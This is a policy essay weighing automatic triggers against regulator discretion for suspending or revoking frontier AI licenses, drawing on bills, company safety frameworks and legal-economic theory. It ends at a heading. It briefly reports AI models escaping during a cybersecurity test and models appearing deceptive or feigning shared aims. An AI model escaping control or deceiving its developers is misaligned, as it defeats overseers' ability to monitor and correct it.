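# Automatic Triggers or Regulator Discretion: How a Frontier AI License Should Be Suspended or Revoked

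## What it means to suspend or revoke a frontier AI license

A frontier AI license would be legal permission to train, deploy or use one of the most capable AI models. A licensing law has to set out when the government would withdraw that permission. Lawmakers could make a license lapse automatically when a test score or the number of accidents crosses a set threshold, or they could let a regulator judge each case. As of December 2026, several American bills would require developers to get approval for their models, but none has become law.

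In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety and global security. (A foundation model learns from broad data and can be used for many purposes, like the models behind ChatGPT.) Their examples of dangerous abilities include designing chemical weapons, exploiting weaknesses in safety-critical software and evading human control. They expected a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, mostly for computing power, so regulation would affect only a handful of companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that names three in the United States: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

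### What a license permits, and the ways to take it away

A license could cover different activities. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Smith (2024) divides frontier model development into three stages: setting up the computing cluster, training the model and deploying it. A government could license each stage separately. Microsoft, for example, would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A single license could also cover all three stages, with conditions the developer must keep meeting. Smith warns against licensing deployment alone, because a foreign state could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster before anyone applied to deploy it.

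Smith does not separately treat a further activity, internal use, in which a developer runs a finished model inside the company, to write code or do research, without releasing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped during a cybersecurity test, so a model can do damage without any customer using it. Some newer drafts take account of internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

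Suspension temporarily withdraws a license, or permission to run a particular model, and allows the developer to regain it. Revocation withdraws the license with no end date, and the developer has to apply again. The practical effect of either depends on which permission the developer loses. A company that loses its deployment license would have to cut off its customers, but it might still be able to use the model internally. If it loses its training license, it would have to stop training, though the models it already sells might stay on the market. A statute needs to specify which activities must stop in each case.

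Withdrawing a license also leaves the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the company's servers. If the developer has already published them, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone can keep a copy even after the license is withdrawn.

A fine takes money but leaves the permission in place. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed fines of at least $1 million for each day of violation in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judges that high enough to stop companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. That may be too confident, because a year of violation would cost at least $365 million, roughly the scale of what Anderljung and colleagues expected a single frontier model to cost, and a developer with a very profitable model might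 well pay. Under a suspension, a developer that obeys the law cannot pay to continue.

An order against a single model is narrower than a suspension of the developer's license. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Lieu's office announced in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, and developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The bill would not require a company to hold a license, and a company under an order could keep training and selling its other models.

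### Rules, standards and discretion

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule because lawmakers set the limit in advance, and drivers can check the dashboard to see whether they are complying. "Drive safely" is a standard because a court decides afterwards whether driving at 90 km/h in fog was safe. For an AI license, a rule might forbid deploying any model that scores above a set level on a specified test of hacking ability, while a standard might forbid deploying a model that poses an "unreasonable risk".

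Discretion is an official's power to choose whether and how to act, within limits set by law. A police officer who lets a speeding driver go is exercising discretion over a rule. Lawmakers can also remove discretion from a standard by requiring the regulator to suspend a license whenever it finds an unreasonable risk. The drafter of a licensing law must therefore decide separately how precisely to define the ground for withdrawal and whether anyone may decline to act on it. An automatic trigger has a precise ground and gives no one the power to decline. A presumptive trigger is just as precise, but it allows the regulator or the developer to show why suspension should not follow.

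Any trigger has five parts, and a drafter has to fill in all of them:

- what the law measures, such as computing power, a test result or a number of accidents
- the threshold, meaning the value at which something happens
- who does the measuring, which could be the developer, a private auditor or the government
- the consequence, from the suspension of one model to the revocation of the whole license
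- the way back, meaning what the developer must show, and to whom, before it may resume

Suppose a statute suspends a deployment license after three serious incidents in twelve months. This rule specifies a measure, a threshold and a consequence, but not whether the developer or the regulator counts the incidents, or whether the license is restored after a fixed period, after a repair or only after a new round of tests. Someone must also decide whether each incident was "serious", so even this seemingly automatic trigger requires some discretion.

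Proposals for AI use four kinds of measure. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown in tests, at which a consequence follows. A harm threshold is an amount of actual or threatened death, injury or damage at which a power or duty applies. An incident count is the number of reportable safety events within a set period.

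Most existing bills instead use such numbers to decide whom and what the law covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that all the current US state bills it studied define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The bills often use a training-compute threshold to determine which companies they cover. A developer that crosses such a threshold takes on duties but does not lose a permission, so using the same number as a ground for suspension would be new.

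### What the licensing proposals provide on withdrawal

Early proposals describe in far more detail how a developer would get a license than how it would lose one. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal's office published a one-page framework that he and Senator Hawley had proposed. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, and their licenses would depend on programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework has no clause on suspension or revocation. A license that depends on conditions presumably ends when the developer stops meeting them, but the senators left open how serious a breach would have to be and who would decide.

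Smith's article goes further on a developer's continuing obligations. He would condition licenses on verified evaluations at regular intervals during training, again before deployment, and continuously afterwards, and he writes of requirements that a developer must meet to "maintain" a license. He also thinks speed may be the most important attribute of a licensing body. But he gives no grounds or procedure for withdrawing a license, so his scheme does not specify what would happen if continuous testing found a dangerous ability in a model already on sale.

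ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has the most elaborate structure. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three licenses:

- a training license for models above 10^25 operations
- a compute license for data centers and cloud providers that operate above 10^17 operations per second
- an application license for companies that build products on a licensed model

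Under the plan, an applicant for a training license would have to submit procedures for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable risk. A board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications, but the plan contains no terms for revoking the license itself. Its only automatic mechanism favors the developer by granting an application license if the product is substantially similar to one already licensed and has no significant upgrade in capability.

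One bill that spells out withdrawal is the New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), which would let the state's Department of State revoke, cancel or suspend a license for a violation of the act or its regulations. The department would first have to give notice and an opportunity to be heard, unless immediate action was necessary to protect the public. Under a separate clause on summary suspension, the department could suspend a license before any hearing if it found that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and recorded that finding in its order. The suspension would begin on the date in the order or when the licensee received a certified copy, whichever was later, and the department would then have to promptly start and decide proceedings on revocation or other action.

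This is discretion under a standard. The department may suspend a license but does not have to, and the standard, "imperatively requires," has no numerical threshold. But the bill would also let the department add causes for suspension and revocation by regulation, so officials could adopt a fixed trigger later without going back to the legislature. The bill's breadth is a serious drawback in a model for frontier AI, because its "high-risk" category includes credit scoring, medical diagnosis and psychological profiling for advertising. Legilist's *A 3356*, a bill-tracking page, lists the bill as still in committee, with its latest action in January 2026.

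Federal bills have mostly relied on bans on deployment. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would prohibit deployment until a model met the bill's safety criteria, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The ban would cover open-source releases and would apply unless the developer was complying with a Department of Energy evaluation program. A developer that stopped complying would immediately be deploying unlawfully, so no official would need to revoke anything. In that respect the ban resembles an automatic trigger, though someone would still have to detect the breach before the daily fines could begin.

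Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would start from the opposite default. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their 2026 summary of the bill, proposes to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that violated the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. That goes well beyond revocation, since a company that has lost its license can apply for another.

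Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which appeared at the turn of December 2026, is the bill closest to a full frontier license. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent verification organizations do the evaluations. They report that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all give a new regulator in the Commerce Department an evaluation regime and give the government the power to block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, so the government could stop a model before most of the system for judging models was in force.

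Two other efforts in Congress resemble developer licensing but would not license developers. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would license the auditors who check developers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Stan noted that they had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

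### The law in December 2026

Three American states have frontier AI laws, all of which rely on disclosure and reporting, backed by fines. California's S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report a threatening incident, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Illinois's S.B. 315, approved in 2026, goes further than the other two by requiring a third-party evaluation.

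New York will also make developers register with a new state office and pay a fee. Registration is a license only if the state can refuse or revoke it and the company may not operate without it. States have been moving away from such powers. California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

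In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework in which participating companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. But after the administration used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw a model, LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote of a "de facto licensing regime." Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Still, developers in the United States hold no formal license that an agency could suspend, and no statute lists the grounds on which they might lose permission to operate.

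No other country appears to issue a license specifically for frontier models either. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the company doesn't need a license to put the model on the market. China probably comes closest. Companies there must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before they launch generative AI services that could influence public opinion. That requirement covers ordinary chatbots as well as the most capable models, but it applies only to services offered to the public, so a developer can train a frontier model and use it internally without an assessment or filing.

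## The case for automatic triggers

Supporters of automatic triggers worry mainly that a regulator would put off suspending a license. By the time a suspension is needed, the model may have millions of users and other companies will have built products on it. Suspension would cause visible disruption, while the danger would still be only a forecast. Waiting a month for more tests would look reasonable, and it would look reasonable again a month later. Bank supervisors have often left failing banks open in roughly this way. An automatic trigger removes the option of waiting because the license lapses without anyone having to decide.

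### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out once people have responded to it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in a 1977 article, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and later received the Nobel prize in economics partly for that work. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will never pay for flood defenses there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government builds the defenses. People expect this and build the houses. Even though the government is competent and means well, it would get a better result if it were unable to reverse its decision.

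The same thing can happen with a license. Suppose that:

- taking care costs the developer 3
- a careful developer's model does no harm, and a careless developer's model does expected harm of 8
- suspending the license costs society 10, because people lose a service they use
- the license is worth 20 to the developer

The units could be hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can lose more than society does because some of its customers would switch to competitors, who gain what it loses. There are four possible outcomes:

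| Outcome | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, keeps its license | 3 | 3 |
| Careless, keeps its license | 0 | 8 |
| Careful, suspended | 23 | 13 |
| Careless, suspended | 20 | 10 |

A regulator with discretion who discovers a careless developer will leave the model running, because society loses 8 if the model keeps running and 10 if it suspends the license. The developer foresees this and doesn't spend the 3 on taking care, so society loses 8 instead of 3. The regulator can threaten to suspend the license, but the developer has no reason to believe the threat.

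Now suppose that an automatic trigger suspends every careless developer. A developer would save 3 by being careless but lose 20 from the suspension, so it takes care, and society loses only 3. The trigger commits the government to a suspension it would regret, but society gains because that commitment deters carelessness and the suspension never happens.

A real trigger would sometimes suspend careful developers too. If it does so with probability p, society's expected cost is 3 + 10p. The expected cost under discretion is 8, so the trigger is better if p is below 0.5. If p is 0.2, for example, the trigger's expected cost is 5.

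That margin depends on developers still taking care when the trigger is unreliable. Suppose the trigger also misses some careless developers, suspending each with probability q. A careless developer then loses 20q on average, while a careful one loses 3 + 20p, so developers are better off taking care only if q exceeds p by more than 0.15. A trigger that suspended 50% of careless developers and 40% of careful ones would not meet that condition, so developers would be careless. Society would then lose 9 on average and would have been better off with discretion.

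The result also depends on the harm being smaller than the losses from suspension. If a careless developer's model had an expected harm of 12, a regulator with discretion would suspend it, the developer would know this, and nobody would need a trigger. So the argument for triggers is weakest for the models that frighten people most, provided that the regulator estimates the danger correctly. Supporters of triggers can answer that the regulator will probably underestimate it, because it can easily count users and revenue but can be talked into a lower estimate of a harm that hasn't happened yet. For example, it would estimate the harm at 8 when it was really 12.

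### Certainty, irreversible harm and equal treatment

Cesare Beccaria wrote in 1764 that a moderate but certain punishment deters people better than a harsh one they hope to escape. Criminologists have since generally found that the chance of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence. Most of that research is about individuals, and a company may be more calculating. For a developer that weighs only expected losses, a 15% chance of losing a license worth 20 is equivalent to a 30% chance of losing 10. Both give an expected loss of 3, which is just enough to make care worthwhile.

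A regulator with discretion can't easily make up for a low chance of punishment by threatening a harsher penalty. Harsher penalties usually do society more harm, which makes the regulator less likely to use them. An official who hesitates to suspend a popular model for six weeks would hesitate much longer over the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill. With an automatic trigger, lawmakers could get the same deterrence from a short suspension.

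Another argument is that some harms are permanent. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories, says the main purpose of fixed limits is to prevent severe and potentially irreversible harm. For example, nobody can undo a leak of model weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A mistaken suspension, by contrast, can end after a few weeks.

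On its own, this argument supports acting early, which a regulator with discretion could also do. It supports an automatic trigger only if there is also reason to worry that the regulator will wait. It also favors triggers that can take effect before anyone gets hurt, such as a capability threshold, over a count of past incidents.

Finally, a fixed trigger treats equal cases equally. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that companies currently set their own thresholds, so the same capability could lead to a pause at one company and a launch at another. Meta's framework called for safeguards only once a model had all the "enabling capabilities" that a threat required, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act on some of them. Ayobami proposes that regulators list example tasks for each level of risk and place a model in a level if it can do any of them,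 or anything equally dangerous. There is a precedent in banking, where the Federal Reserve replaced large banks' own stress scenarios with a common set after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A common threshold also leaves officials less room to favor some companies over others.

### Fixed lines and automatic loss of a license

Few of the people who want fixed limits on AI ask for a license to lapse automatically when a developer crosses one.

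The best-known proposal is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, defines it as a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time. He calls X a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person without special expertise through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that the person might have $50,000, six months, and a chance of success above 10%. A developer with such a model would have to make sure that even a determined user couldn't get this help from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Until it could do both, the developer should neither deploy nor store the model.

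People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment, which is part of the appeal. Someone who expects the capability next year gets safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, hoped that companies would try out such commitments first and that governments would enforce the practical ones, perhaps from about 2026. He thought it too early to write specific ones into law. A developer that reaches his tripwire must add safeguards, but can carry on if it already has them.

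A red line is stricter, because crossing it is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviors too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The campaign asked governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. Its examples include giving AI authority over nuclear launches and building systems that can replicate themselves without human authorization, but it doesn't endorse a particular list. The campaign expects national regulators to license advanced systems, audit them and impose severe penalties, but it doesn't ask for automatic loss of the license.

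Only the British version of ControlAI's licensing plan lacks a clause on revocation. The international version would let the regulator revoke the license of a developer that broke one of four prohibitions, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. The prohibitions are fixed, but the regulator is "empowered" to act on a breach, not required to. One prohibition also depends on the regulator's opinion, since it bars AI systems from accessing external systems to a degree the regulator deems unsafe.

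A critic of the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulators shouldn't allow even a single instance of noncompliance. The critic wanted government auditors to watch training runs, and said a developer that broke the rules could lose its license during one. A co-author replied that nobody knows how to ensure perfect compliance and that the models of the time didn't require it. The critic came close to proposing a one-strike rule but didn't say whether an official would still have to decide to revoke the license.

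Ayobami would set both the risk thresholds and the consequences of reaching them in advance. A developer whose model reached the third of four risk levels could not deploy it without adequate safeguards. If the developer expected the model to reach the fourth level before the next tests, it would have to stop development until it had adequate safeguards. These rules would halt deployment or development automatically, at least on paper, but the developer would keep its license.

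The closest thing to automatic license loss is a metered license enforced by the hardware that runs AI models. Aguirre (2025) proposes it as one option in *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building superintelligence. The license covers only a set amount of training or use, and the model then stops unless the developer gets new permission. This reverses the default, since a regulator who does nothing shuts the model down. But someone still decides whether to renew, and a regulator who wouldn't suspend a popular model would presumably keep renewing its license.

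Time inconsistency is an argument for an automatic consequence, which a fixed line alone doesn't provide. In the worked example, a regulator who knows that a developer has crossed a line, and who can choose whether to revoke its license, still compares 8 with 10. A published line could discourage waiting by making inaction more embarrassing, though it's hard to say how much.

### How companies rewrote their own triggers

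An obvious objection is that people rewrite commitments when they begin to bind. The best evidence in AI comes from companies' voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic's policy paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

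The version log that Anthropic (2026) keeps, together with the account by Williams and Freund, makes it possible to follow the main changes:

- **October 2024.** Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, having finished one round three days late. It also widened an escape clause. The first version let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency"; the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.
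- **May 2025.** It excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month.
- **February 2026.** Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment and turned several future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

Version 3.0 also raised a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks of misalignment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

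I think this history mostly supports the objection. Anthropic abandoned the commitments that might have stopped it, but it kept others that cost it money. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place although it wasn't sure that its model had crossed the threshold, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 lowered none of the safeguards already in use.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it explained the change by saying that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause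 dangerous AI development*).

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the revision. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the alternative might have been a pause lasting years. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He also says that a voluntary, unilateral pause was never a core goal, and his 2024 paper did discuss escape clauses and the need for regulation. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

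Other companies gave themselves similar flexibility. Google DeepMind's first framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, promised to pause development "or implement additional protocols". OpenAI's April 2025 revision let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI still promises to halt development of models with critical cyber-offense abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines, but OpenAI itself decides what is adequate.

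Thresholds can also loosen without anyone rewriting them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists triggers that people would have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and companies have continued development. Perhaps people got used to the danger, or perhaps the 2020 triggers would have been bad ones, stopping models that turned out to be safe enough to use.

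Anthropic did eventually slow down without a commitment to do so. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay, which he said he could extend in January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the model's release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to its training. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model voluntarily, but Anthropic chose how long it would last, and six weeks is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old thresholds might have required.

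### Would a statute hold better?

Supporters of automatic triggers can reply that a law is much harder to rewrite than a company policy. Anthropic can amend its policy whenever it likes, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026. To change a federal statute, both houses of Congress have to pass a bill and the president has to sign it, or Congress has to override a veto.

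A law would also remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for retreating, since it would bind American competitors too, though not developers in China. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, another LessWrong post, argues that a developer under competitive pressure cannot negotiate down external standards. Amodei himself now wants legislation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls for "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, although he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

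Still, Congress has rewritten automatic triggers before. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985 set yearly deficit targets and ordered across-the-board spending cuts if the government missed them. After the Supreme Court struck down part of the mechanism, Congress repaired it in 1987 but also postponed the balanced-budget target from 1991 to 1993. In 1990, facing cuts far larger than it would accept, Congress replaced the targets. The trigger had lasted about five years, longer than Anthropic's pause commitment.

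An AI trigger might be especially vulnerable to repeal. In the worked example, a trigger that deterred perfectly would leave no careless developers to suspend, so every suspension would be a false alarm. The public would see a law that shut down only safe and popular models. Lawmakers could make repeal harder, e.g. by keeping the threshold in the statute and not letting an agency change it by regulation, but that would also make a badly set threshold harder to correct.

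Lawmakers would also have to pass the trigger into law. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, each company that drops its commitment to pause makes a legal trigger less likely. A statute also wouldn't remove the pressure he described inside Anthropic. A developer that runs its own tests would have even more reason to find its model below the threshold if its license were at stake, so the statute would have to assign the testing to someone else.

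## The case for regulator discretion

Even if a government laboratory ran every test, lawmakers would still have to choose the tests and thresholds in advance. Supporters of discretion doubt that anyone can choose them well. They expect a fixed trigger to shut down some harmless models and leave some dangerous ones running, and to make more of these mistakes each year as the technology changes. They would rather have a regulator examine each model and decide.

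### Rules that cover too much and too little

A rule is over-inclusive if it applies to cases that don't involve the problem it was meant to address, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that rules commonly have both faults and can become outdated as circumstances change. He still saw a place for rules, which he thought reduced the effort of making decisions and left less room for official bias, but he disputed the assumption that they are better in general.

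Suppose a law automatically suspends a developer's license if its model scores above 80% on a specified hacking test. The license would be suspended even if the developer let only a few hospitals and banks use the model, to find holes in their own software. And if the test runs only one copy of a model, the law would not apply to a model that scores 70% alone but does far better when a thousand copies work together.

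American food law had a trigger like this for decades. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose, and Congress added a matching clause for dyes in 1960. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces and toxicologists tested more substances, the clauses came to cover risks too small for almost anyone to care about. The Food and Drug Administration wanted to approve the dye Orange No. 17, which it estimated carried a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had no power to make an exception. The National Research Council warned that year that the food clause could keep new pesticides off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996.

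AI changes much faster than food chemistry. Smith notes that even leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems after training and releasing a model. He thinks many models will probably later show dangers that careful testing missed. A drafter can't write a threshold for an ability that nobody has thought of. For example, a trigger that counted only accidents involving customers would have missed the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which happened during the company's own testing.

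A good reply to part of this argument is that lawmakers can write an exception for the hospitals and banks if they can foresee them. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) separates how detailed a law is from when officials fill in the detail. Tax codes and safety regulations draw much finer distinctions than a jury would if simply asked for a fair tax or a safe design. Kaplow writes that people who assume standards are more precise are imagining a decision-maker with almost unlimited time.

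That leaves discretion with an advantage mainly in cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. For frontier AI, there will probably be a lot of those.

### Facts that no trigger measures

A regulator can also weigh facts that a drafter could foresee but couldn't easily quantify. Suppose a model turns out to give useful help with a biological weapon. The regulator could ask whether a fix will take two days or two months, whether hospitals depend on the model, and whether the developer reported the problem itself. It could also check whether a competitor already sells a model with the same ability, in which case suspending one developer would protect hardly anyone.

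In *Optimal Discretion in the Application of Rules*, Shavell (2005) argues that adjudicators, the people who apply a rule, can act on information that the rule leaves out. But their goals may differ from society's, and then their decisions will differ from what society would want. How much discretion they should have depends on the balance between this advantage and this drawback.

Suppose, as before, that society loses 10 from each license suspension. Suppose also that half of the models that cross a threshold would do expected harm of 4 and the other half 20. Unlike the trigger, the regulator can tell the two groups apart.

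- An automatic trigger suspends all of them, at an average cost of 10.
- A regulator who shares society's goals suspends only the dangerous half, at an average cost of 7 (half of 4 plus half of 10).
- A regulator who never suspends anything leaves society with an average cost of 12.

A biased regulator can still do better than the trigger. One who dreads the disruption and puts the harm from a suspension at 15 instead of 10 will still suspend the dangerous models, because they would do harm of 20. Discretion becomes worse than the trigger only when the regulator puts the harm from a suspension at more than double its true value. But if the two kinds of model would do harm of 8 and 12, discretion would reduce the average harm by only 1, and a bias of just over 20% would eliminate that benefit. So discretion is most useful when the cases differ a lot and the regulator can see the difference.

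This example ignores deterrence and time inconsistency, the main arguments for triggers. Supporters of discretion can reply that a regulator who deals with the same few developers for years has a reputation to protect. In the earlier example, suspending a careless developer raised society's loss by 2 compared with leaving its model running. But if the suspension convinces developers that the regulator will suspend those who are careless, they start taking care, and society's loss on every later model falls from 8 to 3. A patient regulator would therefore suspend.

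The reply is reasonable but incomplete. The official who orders the suspension takes the blame immediately, while a successor may get most of the benefit. Bank supervisors also dealt with the same banks year after year and still left failing ones open.

Officials may still exercise discretion when the statute gives them none. Shavell (2004), in *On the Discretion of Adjudicators*, rejects as unrealistic the idea that an adjudicator who has gathered the facts a rule calls for has nothing left to decide. Sunstein similarly argued that rigid rules can lead officials to exercise discretion covertly. If three serious incidents trigger automatic suspension, for example, an official who thinks suspension would be absurd can find that the third wasn't "serious" and never explain the real reason. If this happens often, the trigger stops being a rule in any useful sense. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral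 Analysis and Legal Form*, places rules and standards at two ends of a spectrum and argues that a rule with enough unpredictable exceptions becomes a standard. A statute that grants discretion openly can at least require the official to give reasons.

### What it costs to write a rule

Another argument for discretion is that a good trigger takes a lot of work to write and might hardly ever be useful. The standard analysis is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He credits Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) with earlier versions of several of its points about legal costs and behavior. Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to do the research in advance, while standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what the law requires and an adjudicator has to determine it in each case.

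Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time an official applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 each time. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard has cost 10 + 10n. The standard is cheaper until the tenth use, when both have cost 110, and the rule is cheaper after that.

The United States has perhaps three frontier developers, and suspensions would presumably be rare. If the regulator considered only two suspensions in five years, the standard would cost far less than the rule, 30 compared with 102.

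But this leaves out most of the people who use the law. Kaplow points out that an activity can be frequent even when few disputes about it reach an official. A developer has to predict the law every time it decides whether to release a model, and most of those decisions never lead to a suspension case. Suppose three developers each make four release decisions a year, or 60 in total over five years, and predicting the law costs a developer 1 per decision under the rule and 3 under the standard.

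| Cost over five years | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | 100 | 10 |
| Two suspension cases | 2 | 20 |
| Sixty release decisions | 60 | 180 |
| Total | 162 | 210 |

Now the rule is cheaper. With two suspension cases, its total cost falls below the standard's after 36 release decisions, or three years. A regulator might not notice this, because the developers pay for the predictions. Kaplow mentions the concern that regulators give more weight to their own costs than to private ones, which would lead them to favor standards too much.

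The rule stays cheaper than the standard only if lawmakers don't have to rewrite it, or can do so for less than 48. If they rewrote it once in the five years, at the same cost as the first version, its total would rise to 262. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year but not the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it would be right only in the first year, while a standard that requires all cost-justified precautions would be right in both. Hacking tests for AI models probably go out of date at least as quickly as that rule.

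Kaplow finds this argument less persuasive. He notes that legislatures and agencies often revise tax and environmental rules, and that a rule gives people useful guidance in the meantime. A standard can adapt without a new vote in Congress, but developers then have to guess how much it has changed. Raising a number in a regulation might also take much less work than writing the regulation did.

Tying the standard to what other companies do would be a poor choice for frontier AI, even though it would let the standard adapt while staying predictable for developers. Korobkin notes that a standard of commercial reasonableness can be easier to follow than a complex rule, because a company only has to look at its competitors. But there are so few frontier developers that they would be setting the standard for themselves, and several have already loosened their own safety policies.

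Legal costs probably shouldn't decide whether suspension is automatic or left to a regulator. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so lawyers' bills matter less than a wrong decision. Kaplow thinks precision in individual decisions is worth more for licenses than for penalties, because a licensing decision controls what happens next. A wrongly imposed fine for an old spill can't change how much was spilled, but wrongly suspending a license takes a safe service away from its users, and wrongly leaving one in place lets a dangerous model keep running. That favors a careful look at each model, although developers would still need some idea of how the regulator would decide before paying for training.

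### Starting with principles and adding rules later

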